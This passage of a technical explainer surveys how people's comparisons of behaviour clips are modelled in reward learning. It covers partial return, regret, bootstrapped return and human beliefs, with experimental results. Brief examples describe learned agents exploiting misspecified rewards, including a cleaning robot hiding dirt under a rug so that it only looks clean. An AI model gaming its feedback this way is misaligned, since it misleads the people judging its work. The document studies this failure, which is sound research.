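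The second kind matters if the task changes. A gamble with equal chances of 11 and −10 is worth 0.5 on average, and so is one with equal chances of 1 and 0, so the regret model predicts the same preferences for both. If the chance of winning falls to one in ten, the first gamble is worth −7.9 and the second 0.1. An observer who inferred the second pair of rewards when the first was correct would then recommend a gamble that loses 7.9 on average. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on the next state, a reward function learned from such data can be almost arbitrary wherever the transition probabilities have changed.

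Partial return can do better on this point. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons based on partial return determine the reward of every possible step if the noise is exactly logistic, the discount factor is known and people compare segments of every length, including empty ones. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) describes the regret model as having the more desirable identifiability properties. That is fair if the aim is to find good policies for the same task and the form of people's mistakes is uncertain, but it is less clear if the aim is to learn rewards that remain valid in a new task.

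### Fitting the model

The regret model is harder to fit than the partial-return model. The optimal values V* and Q* depend on the reward function, so the computer would have to solve the whole task again whenever it adjusts its candidate reward function. Rust faced the same problem with the bus engines.

Knox and colleagues avoid most of this work by using successor features. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features of each step, such as whether the vehicle hit a roadblock. The observer knows the features and has to infer the weights. For a given policy, a state's successor features are the expected totals of each feature from that state on, with later steps discounted. The state's value under that policy is the sum of these totals, each multiplied by its weight.

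The totals do not depend on the weights, so the computer can calculate them once for a library of policies and reuse them for every candidate reward function. In the corridor there is one feature, the number of steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a library of two policies gives these values at cell 5:

| Policy | Discounted number of steps | Value at −1 per step | Value at +1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
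| Walk straight to the goal | 4.9 | −4.9 | 4.9 |
| Walk away forever | 100 | −100 | 100 |

The largest value in each column is the estimate of V*. Here both estimates are exact, because the library contains the best possible policy in each case. In general, the estimate can be too low but never too high, because no policy can do better than the best possible one. The computer estimates Q* in the same way and subtracts it from the estimate of V* to get the regret of each step.

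The method comes from *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which shows why a library of policies is useful even if it does not contain the best one. If the values are exact, always taking the action with the highest value under any policy in the library does at least as well as following any single policy in it.

The policy with the largest value can change abruptly as the weights change, which makes the fitting harder. Knox and colleagues therefore replaced the largest value with an average that gives most of the weight to the largest values.

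To build the library, Knox and colleagues generated random reward functions and found the best policy for each, until 300 in a row had added no new policy. They then removed any policy that was optimal for the true reward function, since an observer would be unlikely to have one in practice. The method also needs suitable features, and it is hard to know which policies to include for a complicated task. The loss spiked repeatedly during fitting, so they kept the weights from the round with the lowest loss. Some later methods avoid estimating V* and Q* by learning a policy without a separate reward function.

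### Tests on simulated preferences

To test the models with limited data, Knox and colleagues generated 100 random delivery tasks. In each one, a vehicle moves around a grid with a destination and, usually, some cells that carry a penalty for entering or end the run in failure. The grids ranged from 5 by 3 to 10 by 15 cells. Each segment consisted of three random moves from a random starting cell.

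Each model labelled the same pairs of segments using the true rewards, and was then used to infer the rewards from its own labels. This tests how well each model would work if people followed it perfectly. The best policy for the inferred rewards was scored by the true rewards, on a scale where random movement scores 0 and the best policy for the true rewards scores 1. The table shows how many of the 100 tasks had a score above 0.9.

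| Number of comparisons | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 51 | 66 | 83 | 90 | 97 | 95 | 96 |
| Partial return | 41 | 52 | 73 | 80 | 86 | 90 | 91 |

The regret model did better for every number of comparisons tested, with or without noise in the labels, and the difference in scores was statistically significant except with three comparisons. With 3,000 comparisons, there were eight tasks on which only the regret model succeeded and three on which only the partial-return model did. The data included segments that ended early. Without them, the partial-return model did worse and the regret model was unaffected.

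In another test, some cells ended the run with a gamble, as in the example of the two prizes. The regret model succeeded on all ten tasks for each of four combinations of win and loss. With a win of 1,000 and a loss of 50, the partial-return model failed on all ten, even with noisy labels. With a win of 100 and a loss of 1,000, it failed on all ten without noise but succeeded on all ten with noisy labels, so in that case the mistakes in the labels supplied the missing information.

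The regret model's lead over the partial return model shrank as segments got longer. With noiseless labels and segments of 20 steps, the two models did about equally well, and partial return was sometimes slightly better. This makes sense because a longer segment includes more of the consequences of its early decisions.

Knox and colleagues also trained each model on labels generated by the other. Both did worse than they had on their own labels, but the regret model did worse with partial-return labels than the partial-return model did with regret labels. Learning with the regret model may therefore suffer more when the model doesn't match people's actual preferences.

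## What people's comparisons of behaviour show

To find out how people compare segments, Knox and colleagues asked them to judge short drives by a delivery van. The researchers had set the rewards, so they could calculate the partial return and regret of every drive and check which better predicted people's answers.

### The delivery task

The van moves around a grid of ten by ten cells, one cell at a time. The rewards are sums of money.

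| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching the destination, which ends the run | +50 |
| Hitting a sheep, which ends the run | −50 |
| Any other move on a white road | −1 |
| Any other move on brick | −2 |
| Entering a cell with a coin | 1 more |
| Entering a cell with a roadblock | 1 less |

Coins stay in place after the van collects them, but at best a coin cancels the cost of the move, so the van can't make money by driving in circles. The best plan from every cell ends at the destination. A van that drives into a house or the edge of the grid doesn't move but still pays for fuel.

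Knox and colleagues designed the task so that people could easily recognise bad driving but would struggle to find the best route from most cells. This made the test harder for the regret model, which assumes that people can tell good decisions from bad ones.

The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. The instructions gave the rewards in dollars and described the goal as making the van as profitable as possible. Participants practised on maps that each taught one or two rules, and then drove twice on the map used in the test. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, most of them three moves long. They could choose either segment, call the two the same, or answer "can't tell". The researchers left the "can't tell" answers out of the analysis.

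Of the 143 participants, Knox and colleagues removed 58 who did poorly on a quiz about the rules. They removed another 35 who had preferred a segment in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. This left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models favour different segments, because the other pairs give less evidence about which model is right. The pairs were therefore not a random sample of driving.

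### How well each score predicted the answers

The logistic rule's predictions depend on how much a dollar matters to people. Knox and colleagues therefore multiplied all the rewards by a number that they fitted separately for each model. They fitted it on nine tenths of the preferences, tested the model on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had used every preference for testing once.

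| Model | Average loss | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Three fitted weights (explained below) | 0.548 | 58% |

The last column expresses the loss as a probability. A model that assigned a 56% probability to every answer people chose would have the same loss as the regret model.

The gap between 54% and 56% compounds with each comparison, so over 100 comparisons the regret model makes the full set of answers about 110 times as probable as the partial-return model does. The percentages are low for all the models partly because the pairs were difficult and partly because each answer of "same" adds at least 0.69 to the loss, however good the model is. Adding a constant chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, did not improve any of the models.

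Knox and colleagues also tested more directly whether people consider anything beyond the rewards within a segment. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, they checked whether the answers varied with the change in state value, which is the value of the last state minus that of the first. If people judged only by partial return, there should have been no relationship. Only two differences in partial return, 1 and 2 dollars, had enough informative pairs for the test. In both cases, the rank correlation between the answers and the change in state value was about 0.3 or more (p < 0.0001).

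### Half the weight for the starting point

The best-fitting model in the table has three weights, one for each part of the regret formula. Averaged over the ten rounds of fitting, its score for a segment was

0.34 × partial return + 0.32 × V*(last state) − 0.18 × V*(first state)

The partial-return model would give no weight to the values of the first and last states, and the regret model would give those two values and the rewards in the segment weights of equal size. People gave the last state almost as much weight as the rewards, but the first state only about half as much.

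Suppose one van is three cells from the destination on a plain white road and drives straight there. Its partial return is 48, from two moves worth −1 each and an arrival worth 50. Another van starts ten cells away and drives three cells in the right direction, for a partial return of −3. Neither driver makes a mistake, so the regret model predicts an even split. The fitted weights give the first van a score of 7.7 and the second 5.7, so they predict that 88% of people will prefer the van that arrives.

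The same disagreement arose in the earlier example of the walker who steps into the goal and the one who is still far from it. People seem to make only partial allowance for a bad start. However, the weights are averages, so they would look the same if half the participants allowed fully for the starting point and the others ignored it.

### Recovering the rewards from the answers

Knox and colleagues then hid the rewards and used each model to infer them from the answers. They scored the results as they had in the simulated tasks, with 0 for random driving and 1 for the best policy.

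To see how much data each model needed, the researchers divided the preferences into equal sets and trained both models separately on each set. With sets of about 18, 36 or 91 preferences, the regret model scored above 0.9 more often. The difference in scores was significant for the two larger sizes (p = 0.003 and 0.007) but not for sets of 18 (p = 0.08). With 181 or more preferences, both models always scored above 0.9, though the regret model still usually did slightly better, for instance on seven of the ten sets of 181.

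They also tried the inferred rewards on 100 other maps with the same true rewards. The regret model did better with some amounts of data and about the same with others, including the full dataset.

These results depend on data that the researchers added to help the partial-return model. In each of their original 1,437 preferences, the two vans made the same number of moves before their runs ended. As in the corridor, such pairs can't show under partial return whether an extra move costs or earns money. With these preferences alone, the regret model scored 0.999 and the partial-return model scored −12.7, far worse than random driving, probably because its van had learned to keep driving forever.

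Knox and colleagues then collected the remaining preferences, some of which involved segments that ended early. When they removed those early endings, the partial-return model fell back to −12.7. The partial-return model can therefore work well with real answers, but only if the researcher knows which comparisons to ask for.

The model with three weights predicted people's answers best, but the regret model matched or beat it at recovering useful rewards for every amount of data. The regret model also matched or beat a model that left out the first state's value.

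### Teaching people to use a particular score

If people can judge in more than one way, researchers might be able to influence which way they choose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in a 2025 study, revised in April 2026. They tried to change how people turned known rewards into preferences, without changing the rewards.

In the first method, people saw a score for each segment while they compared segments. One group saw the segment's partial return and another saw its regret, labelled "opportunity cost". This is only a proof of concept, because anyone who could calculate these scores would already know the rewards and would not need people's comparisons.

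The second method trained people to calculate a score. One group learned the "score so far", which is partial return. Another learned the "biggest possible final score", which is partial return plus the best return still available at the end of the segment. The two segments in each pair started from the same cell, so this second score ranks them exactly as regret does. People practised on 18 pairs and received feedback on 12 of them. For the real comparisons, the question named the score they had learned, so the experiment tested training and wording together.

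A follow-up tested whether the training carried over to a new task. People learned to use a score in the delivery-van task and then compared segments from a game in which the goal is to get a spaceship to Earth. Its rewards were different, such as −5 for an ordinary move and −15 for flying through asteroids.

The simplest method was to change only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Another group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to favour partial return, and a third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to favour regret.

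The table shows how often people chose the segment with the better score. The p-values come from a separate comparison of how probable the answers were under the target model.

| Method | Target score | People (target group, control) | Match in control group | Match in target group | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Partial return | 64, 50 | 49% | 75% | < 0.01 |
| Display | Regret | 65, 50 | 56% | 76% | < 0.01 |
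| Training | Partial return | 10, 10 | 54% | 76% | < 0.01 |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | 69% | 75% | < 0.01 |
| Training, then new task | Partial return | 10, 10 | 60% | 86% | < 0.01 |
| Training, then new task | Regret | 10, 10 | 73% | 73% | > 0.05 |
| Question | Partial return | 9, 9 | 55% | 65% | < 0.05 |
| Question | Regret | 9, 9 | 70% | 69% | 0.69 |

The measured effect of displaying a score was large, but some of it could come from differences in the mix of pairs each group judged. Pairs in which one run ended early made up 46% of the comparisons for the partial-return group and 41% for the regret group, but 21% for the control group. The training and question experiments avoided this problem by giving every group the same 500 pairs.

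Training people to follow regret did not carry over to the spaceship game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning a difficult score and then a second game tired people out. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), people trained on regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, which is still fairly easy but significantly higher than the 1.2 given by those trained on partial return. People trained on regret also felt less able to work out the score. The researchers add that untrained people already followed regret fairly closely, which left less room for improvement.

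People found regret harder to calculate but agreed with it more. In the first training experiment, those who had learned the biggest possible final score rated their agreement with it at 6.3 out of 7 on average, while those who had learned the score so far rated their agreement with that score at 4.2. The spaceship experiment produced similar averages of 6.6 and 4.8.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that the training did not simply teach people the rewards better. They reason that a group that understood the rewards better should have fitted both models better than the other groups did, and no group did. They had also excluded people who failed a quiz on the rules.

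The small groups are a more serious weakness. With only nine people in a group, two or three unusual people could account for the ten-point effect of the question about immediate outcomes. The statistical tests compared individual answers, but answers from the same person are likely to be similar, so the p-values probably make the evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers also excluded people unevenly in the first training experiment, removing 9 of 19 from both the control group and the partial-return group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group.

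Influencing people usually improved the inferred rewards when the learner used the matching model, even with the regret training that failed to carry over. The main exception was training towards partial return on the delivery task. The learner often did badly there, at least partly because the data lacked suitable early endings. Adding 50 artificial preferences about runs that reached the destination early improved the results.

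### What the control groups add

The control groups in these experiments also show what people do without guidance. In all four, regret matched more answers than partial return did, by 7 percentage points in the display experiment and by 13 to 15 in the others.

The first training experiment helps with a doubt about the original delivery study, whose practice sessions may have encouraged participants to think in terms of regret. In the display experiment, everyone, including the control group, saw the opportunity cost of their own driving during practice. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that they taught these people by the same procedure as Knox and colleagues, so participants in the original study may have seen it too. The display experiment's control group may even be largely the same people as in the original study, since it had 50 members and 1,793 preferences. But the control group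 in the first training experiment saw only the score so far while practising, which if anything should have favoured partial return, and regret still matched 69% of their answers, compared with 54% for partial return.

The later control groups show that people care where a segment leads, but they can't confirm that people allow for its starting point. Both segments in each pair began in the same cell, so the value of the first state cancelled out. The evidence about the starting point comes mainly from the original study, in which people gave it half the weight that regret requires.

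The two studies also share four authors and a very similar task, so the second is not an independent replication. In both, the researchers taught participants the rewards, and participants knew that the goal was to earn as much as possible over the whole run. This may have made them think about what would happen after the segment ended. People comparing clips of an unfamiliar robot, with no stated goal, might think about this less.

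### Adding luck with random tunnels

Chance plays no part in the ordinary delivery task, so the answers cannot show whether people judge decisions or results.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore added random tunnels, like those in their earlier example, to the map. There is no penalty for entering one. Entering a tunnel is a good decision far from the destination, because the van may come out much closer, but a bad one near the destination. So a bad decision can still leave the van in a better place.

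Three groups of ten people compared segments on this map. The control group again said which path they preferred, and another group said which path reflected better decision-making. The third group answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to draw attention to both the rewards and where the van ended up.

| Target score | Match in control group | Match in target group | p |
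|---|---|---|---|
| Change in expected return | 68% | 69% | 0.88 |
| Regret | 66% | 61% | 0.41 |

Neither question moved people significantly towards its target. The question about starting moved them towards regret instead (p < 0.05 in the main text, p < 0.01 in an appendix). This is one surprising result among many tests, so it could easily be due to chance. The wording is also ambiguous, since the path someone would "start with" might mean the one that begins with a better decision.

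The control group's answers matched the two scores almost equally well, at 68% and 66%. The scores can differ only when a segment includes a trip through a tunnel, so these overall percentages are a crude way to compare them. A better test would use more people and only pairs in which a bad decision turned out well or a good one turned out badly. Until someone runs such a test, these answers give little reason to prefer either account.

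Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that researchers could deliberately ask people about both outcomes and decisions. Answers about outcomes would show that winning the lottery is better than losing it, while answers about decisions would show that buying a ticket is a mistake. Together they would contain more information about the person's rewards than either kind alone. So far, however, asking about decisions has not reliably changed how people answer.

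Other features of the situation may matter as much as the wording. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Lauren Treiman and others in which people changed their answers when they believed their answers would train an AI system. Some of them overrode their own judgement to teach the system a norm. People who compare two clips can therefore be trying to teach the system, much as people did when they praised and criticised the virtual dogs.

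### Letting a network find the score

Instead of choosing between return and regret, researchers can let a neural network learn from the answers which parts of a segment matter. *Preference Transformer* (2023) introduced a model of this kind. It keeps the logistic rule but calculates the score of a segment as

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

In *PEARL*'s (2023) version of the formula, each reward r depends on everything in the segment up to that moment, not just on the current state and action. Each weight w depends on the whole segment. The weights add up to 1, and the network sets them by comparing every moment with the others.

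The weights allow for the possibility that people may judge a clip mainly by its most striking moment, which partial return and regret both rule out. Suppose one clip has rewards of −1, −1 and −10, and another has −4 at each of three moments. Both total −12, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. If the network gives the worst moment of the first clip a weight of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, that clip scores −8.2. The steady clip scores −4 whatever its weights are, so the weighted model predicts that 99% of people will prefer it.

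*Preference Transformer* reports significantly better results than existing methods in experiments with simulated navigation, walking and robot arms. The model's largest weights tended to fall on events critical to people's decisions. This is evidence against treating all moments alike, but not against regret in particular, because most of a segment's regret also arises when a serious mistake is made. The paper leaves combining its approach with other preference models to future work.

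Assmus and colleagues place their own model, in which people extrapolate the learner's current behaviour, between partial return and regret. The model is consistent with the finding that people care where a segment leads, but it assumes they expect the learner to carry on as it does now, not to play optimally, after the segment. State values in the delivery experiments were all calculated assuming optimal play, so the experiments do not show which future people had in mind.

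People may also discount later rewards differently from the standard formula, in which each step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor. Knox and colleagues note that psychologists and economists have found that people generally do not discount this way. One popular alternative is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls quickly over the first few steps of delay and more slowly after that. Knox and colleagues suggest it as a candidate for models of preferences but did not test it. Segments of three moves would not suit such a test well, because they leave little room for delay.

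A flexible model that predicts people's choices well may not show how they judge behaviour. Optimal advantages can take the place of rewards, as they did under reward shaping, so a network trained to find "rewards" may fit people who judge by regret as well as it fits those who judge by partial return. The delivery study could distinguish the two because the researchers had fixed the rewards and taught them to the participants.

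## When the person's picture of the future is wrong

To judge a decision by its regret, a person has to imagine what would happen next. The regret model assumes that they imagine the agent acting optimally from then on, in the environment as it really is. They might instead imagine optimal actions in an environment they have misunderstood, or imagine what the agent would actually do, including its mistakes. These pictures can lead to different preferences, so an observer who assumes the wrong one may infer a goal that the person doesn't have.

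### A row that seems to wrap around

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. In a simplified version, the robot moves along a row of cells numbered 1 to 10, with the treasure in cell 10. Each step has a reward of −1, and the run ends at the treasure. A robot that steps left from cell 1 hits a wall and stays where it is. But the person believes that the row wraps around, so that a robot stepping left from cell 1 would reappear in cell 10.

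Two clips start in cell 2. In one, the robot takes a single step left to cell 1. In the other, it takes two steps right to cell 4.

| Score | One step left | Two steps right | Chance of preferring left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | 73% |
| Partial return plus best future, if the row wraps | −2 | −6 | 98% |
| Partial return plus best future, if it doesn't | −10 | −8 | 12% |

Both clips start in the same cell, so regret gives the same percentages as the last two rows.

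If a learner knows about the wall, assumes that the person does too, and interprets the person's preferences as regret, it will conclude that stepping left is the best action in cells 1 to 4. In cell 1, a step left only hits the wall, so the learner has to infer that the person values hitting the wall. A robot trained on this goal would go to cell 1 from anywhere in the left part of the row and push against the wall forever.

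Marklund and Van Roy propose bootstrapped return instead. It scores a segment as

Σr + V(last state)

where V is the person's own estimate of the rewards still to come, right or wrong. The learner fits r and V together. It can separate them because V counts only once, at the end of the segment. Suppose a third clip shows the robot stepping from cell 2 to cell 1 and then hitting the wall once. This clip ends in the same cell as the first one, so V is the same, but its score is −3 instead of −2. The learner can therefore work out that hitting the wall costs 1, and that the person likes cell 1 only for what they expect to happen next.

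Similarly, a person may prefer chess clips in which a player captures the opponent's queen only because they expect the capture to lead to a win. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) construct a simple example in which even a slight confusion of means with ends makes a learner perform poorly as measured by the true rewards.

The argument against regret assumes that people judge an action by what they think it does. For someone who believes that the row wraps, stepping left from cell 1 has zero regret, even if the clip shows the robot staying where it is. A real viewer might well think the step was wrong. Suppose the viewer instead scored the clip by its partial return plus their value of the last state shown minus their value of the first. Their false values would then act like a potential in reward shaping, and a learner that treated these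 scores as sums of rewards and planned ahead could still find the way to the treasure. Marklund and Van Roy ran no experiments with people, so it is unclear how often people would make the mistake in their example.

### From preferences between clips to goals

Marklund and Van Roy prove that bootstrapped return can separate goals from beliefs under two axioms about lotteries, which here are probability distributions over endless courses of behaviour.

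The first axiom is that some reward function r expresses the person's preferences between lotteries. The person considers lottery F at least as good as lottery G exactly when

limit as γ → 1 of [expected return of F − expected return of G] ≥ 0

With γ so close to 1, the lottery with the higher average reward per step wins, and temporary gains matter only if the averages are equal.

The second axiom connects lotteries to segments. The person has in mind a policy π and transition probabilities P, which together generate an imagined future after any segment. For any two segments h and h′,

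h is at least as good as h′ if and only if F(h) is at least as good as F(h′)

where F(h) is the lottery that begins with h and then follows π and P. Both π and P can be wrong. But the person must believe that the effects of a segment eventually fade, so that the long-run share of time spent in each state doesn't depend on where the segment ended.

The alignment theorem has two parts:

1. There are functions r and V such that the person's preferences between segments follow the bootstrapped return Σr + V(last state).
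2. If any r and V reproduce all these preferences, then r also expresses the person's preferences between lotteries.

The second part means that a learner can look for any pair of functions that fits, keep r and throw V away.

The core of the proof is a subtraction. An endless sum of rewards may be infinite, so Marklund and Van Roy subtract r̄, the average reward per step in the imagined future. The total after a segment is then finite, because the segment's effects fade:

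value of F(h) = Σ(r − r̄) + V(last state)

Here V(s) is the expected total of r − r̄ from state s onwards. The person's beliefs affect the fitted rewards only through r̄, which is the same in every state. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the ranking of endless futures, though it would matter if behaviour could end the task early, as in the corridor.

### Two believers with the same goal

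To illustrate the theorem, Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who want a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid and stay there. The corner has a reward of 1 and every other cell has 0. Both expect the robot to get closer to the corner on 90% of its steps and to stand still on the rest. One knows the grid has walls, while the other believes it wraps around.

Both people imagine that the robot ends up in the corner and stays there, so r̄ is 1. V is then minus the number of steps they expect the robot to need. From the bottom left corner, the first person counts eight moves, so V is about −8.9. The second counts two moves through the walls, so V is about −2.2.

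The simulated people compared random walks of length three and chose between them by the logistic rule, with bootstrapped return as the score. The learner recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1. That is a lot of data for a grid of 25 cells, and about eight times as many preferences as Knox and colleagues collected in the delivery study.

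The researchers had made the problem harder by leaving out pairs of walks that ended in the same cell. When all the walks ended in the same cell, V cancelled out of each comparison and the learner needed less data. When the researchers multiplied the first person's V by up to 8, learning slowed because the imagined future then influenced the choices much more than the rewards did. Beliefs about the future matter most in tasks with distant consequences, so this method may also need the most data for those tasks.

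### Which learner works for which person

An observer rarely knows which score people use, so Marklund and Van Roy ask what happens if the learner assumes a different one. The table shows whether the learner would recover the person's goal given unlimited data.

| People judge by | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
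| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return covers the first row because it becomes partial return if V is zero everywhere. In the second row, all three learners succeed because optimal advantages can replace rewards in the same environment. The third row is a serious limitation, because assuming bootstrapped return does not help if people judge by regret and misunderstand the environment.

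In the last row, a learner that assumes partial return can mistake the value of the state an action happened to lead to for the action's own reward. Suppose two actions in the same state have rewards of 0 and 0.5, but the clip of the first ends in a state that the person values at 1, and the clip of the second in a state valued at −1. The bootstrapped returns are 1 and −0.5, so 82% of people prefer the first clip. If such pairs are common enough in the data, the learner will infer that the first action has the higher reward.

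For the "No" in the first row, Marklund and Van Roy use an example with two states, called good and bad. In each state the agent can stay or move to the other one. With a small cost of 0.1 for staying in the good state, the rewards are:

| | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Good state | −0.1 | 0 |
| Bad state | −1 | −1 |

The best plan is to stay in the good state and lose 0.1 per step, because an agent that leaves will lose 1 on its next step whatever it does. But a person who compares single steps by partial return will slightly prefer leaving to staying. A learner that assumes people choose by regret treats this preference as already accounting for the future, so it ranks leaving above staying and leaves.

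The example is a little weaker than Marklund and Van Roy suggest. They have the person compare steps drawn at random from both states. If every pair of steps is equally common, the person mostly prefers either step in the good state to either step in the bad one. The regret model cannot represent this, because the best action in each state must have zero regret. The closest fit gives staying and moving in the good state the same regret, so the learner has no reason to prefer one over the other. Their stronger conclusion holds if the person compares only steps that start in the same state.

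In the delivery study, people gave the value of the first state about half the weight that regret requires, which puts them between the rows for bootstrapped return and regret. Marklund and Van Roy note that their model could include a term for the first state, which would cover this case.

### What the theorem requires

The theorem defines rewards on states that the person can observe. If a cleaning robot sweeps dirt under a rug and the clip shows only a tidy floor, the person's preferences will favour the appearance of cleanliness. Marklund and Van Roy leave this problem to later work.

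The person must also believe that the effects of a segment fade. This is reasonable when a robot will eventually reach its goal whatever it does first. It is less reasonable when the damage is permanent, such as a collapsed bridge that makes every later journey longer, because the average reward then depends on what happened in the segment.

Finally, the person's beliefs have to stay the same throughout. Someone who repeatedly sees a robot hit a wall will probably stop believing that the row wraps around, and V will change partway through the data. Marklund and Van Roy suggest modelling people who update their beliefs as they watch.

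The approach has an advantage over inferring goals from people's actions because a clip shows outcomes as well as actions, so the person can see to some extent whether the robot is achieving what they want. Separating goals from beliefs may require stronger assumptions when an observer has only the person's own actions. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) deals with this by first inferring how a person thinks their controls work, then using those beliefs to infer rewards from other behaviour. In its simulations, standard inverse reinforcement learning failed on demonstrations by users who misunderstood their controls, but recovered accurate rewards once it included their beliefs.

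A demonstrator's false belief does not always cause a large error in the inferred rewards. In simulations where demonstrators underestimated the chance of slipping, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) found that the error depended mainly on how much the belief changed their behaviour.

### Evidence that people's beliefs affect their feedback

Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, studied ratings of a robot's behaviour. In their model, a person works out how the robot should act, given their own goal and their beliefs about what its actions do, and rates the robot higher the more closely its actions match this plan. The learner infers the goal and the beliefs at the same time.

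In one simulation, the person believed the robot's "up" and "down" controls were reversed. Gong and Zhang's method recovered the rewards fairly well, while two methods that assumed correct beliefs moved towards the opposite of the true rewards.

Gong and Zhang also asked people to rate a robot that fetches coffee. On rainy days it could use an umbrella to stay dry, but it might then spill the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and another a simpler mobile robot, with 12 valid responses in each group. The humanoid was less likely to spill, but people expected it to spill more. They also said they cared more about the humanoid getting wet. Their method correctly inferred this difference from the ratings, while a version that assumed people's beliefs were correct inferred the opposite. The groups were very small. Many combinations of goals and beliefs can also explain the same ratings, so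 the method depends on its starting assumptions about both.

In a larger experiment, *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) directly tested whether beliefs change feedback. The 211 participants helped plan an elf's route to a cookie across a grid with holes. Some read that the ground was stable, and others that it was slippery near the holes. Everyone had the same goal, and nobody saw the elf move, so nobody could learn from the results.

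People who thought slipping was more likely favoured routes further from the holes. They did so whether they were comparing two routes, correcting a route or placing obstacles to interrupt one, so changing the type of feedback would not remove the problem. The instructions also affected feedback in ways that the measured belief about slipping did not explain. Some people may have taken the warning in the instructions as a hint about which route to choose. The experiment shows that beliefs affect feedback, but the researchers did not fit a reward function to see how much this effect would mislead a learner.

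### What this particular agent can do

A person may understand the environment perfectly and still expect the agent to make mistakes. Suppose a car can take a cliff road in 10 minutes or a safe road in 15, and going over the cliff is as bad as losing 100 minutes. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly. But if it has a 10% chance of going over, the cliff road is equivalent to 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 20 minutes on average, so the safe road is better. A learner that assumes regret could wrongly infer from a preference for the safe road that the person dislikes cliffs, and might still avoid them after it had learned to drive well.

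In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) use a similar example to argue that people should sometimes allow for the agent's limits. Their preference model replaces the optimal advantage with the advantage under the policy the person expects the agent to follow after training. They define the ideal belief as the one that leads people to give preferences that produce the best trained agent. If the agent can learn any policy and people give unlimited preferences without mistakes, the ideal is to assume the agent will act optimally, as the regret model does.

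Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage from a false belief. Suppose people compare single steps without noise, and the person's estimate of one action's value differs from the ideal by δ. The trained agent's expected return then falls by at most

δ / (1 − γ)

The error can make the person prefer the wrong action only if it is larger than the gap between that action and the best one, so each wrong choice loses at most δ. Dividing by 1 − γ covers the worst case, in which the agent faces this choice at every step. With γ = 0.99, an error of 1 could lead to a loss of up to 100, but usually the agent would face the choice only occasionally and lose much less.

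A test of this idea used simulated preferences on a grid with dangerous cliffs. The agent acted randomly some fraction of the time, and the simulated person's assumption about that fraction could be right or wrong. The table shows the trained agent's average return.

| Person assumes | Agent: 0% random | Agent: 10% random | Agent: 30% random | Agent: 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% random | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
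| 10% random | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% random | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% random | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief was best in three of the four columns. But assuming too much skill was the safer mistake, at least in this task, because assuming perfect play was never more than about 1.1 below the best result, while underestimating a perfect agent lowered the result by 4.4 or more.

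Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether people's beliefs about an agent affect their preferences. One group watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone compared pairs of legal drives, one faster and one more cautious. The final analysis included 46 people per group and only the answers they were extremely confident about. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. The group without a video did not differ significantly from either.

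The crash video also lowered people's opinion of the car's skills, judging by their written comments. But it may have made them care more about safety in general, which would be a change in their goals as well as their beliefs about the car. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing people representative examples of what the agent currently does before asking for preferences. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose including the person's beliefs about the AI's behaviour in the model that interprets their feedback, and analyse how much ambiguity about the person's values remains.

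The SP3O model, from Assmus and colleagues, takes the agent's current behaviour as the imagined future. For a segment of L steps, the score is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(L−2) r_(L−1) + γ^(L−1) Q(last state, last action)

where Q is the person's estimate of the action value under the policy they are watching. This is a form of bootstrapped return.

Errors in this estimate matter less when segments are longer, because discounting shrinks them more. With γ = 0.99, 96% of the error remains after a segment of 5 steps and 61% after one of 50. But people can compare fewer long segments in the same viewing time. In simulations of a running robot, the best segment length increased with the total amount of footage that the simulated raters could judge. These raters based their estimate of the future on what the robot actually did next, so the experiments do not show how well the method would work with people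 who expect something else.

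## Learning a reward function or a policy from regret-based preferences

Most programs that learn from human comparisons assume that people judge by partial return. The delivery study suggests that people often judge by something closer to regret, yet these programs have learned many tasks well. In 2023, Knox and colleagues tried to explain this success by working out what such a program learns if people judge by regret.

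### Advantage mistaken for reward

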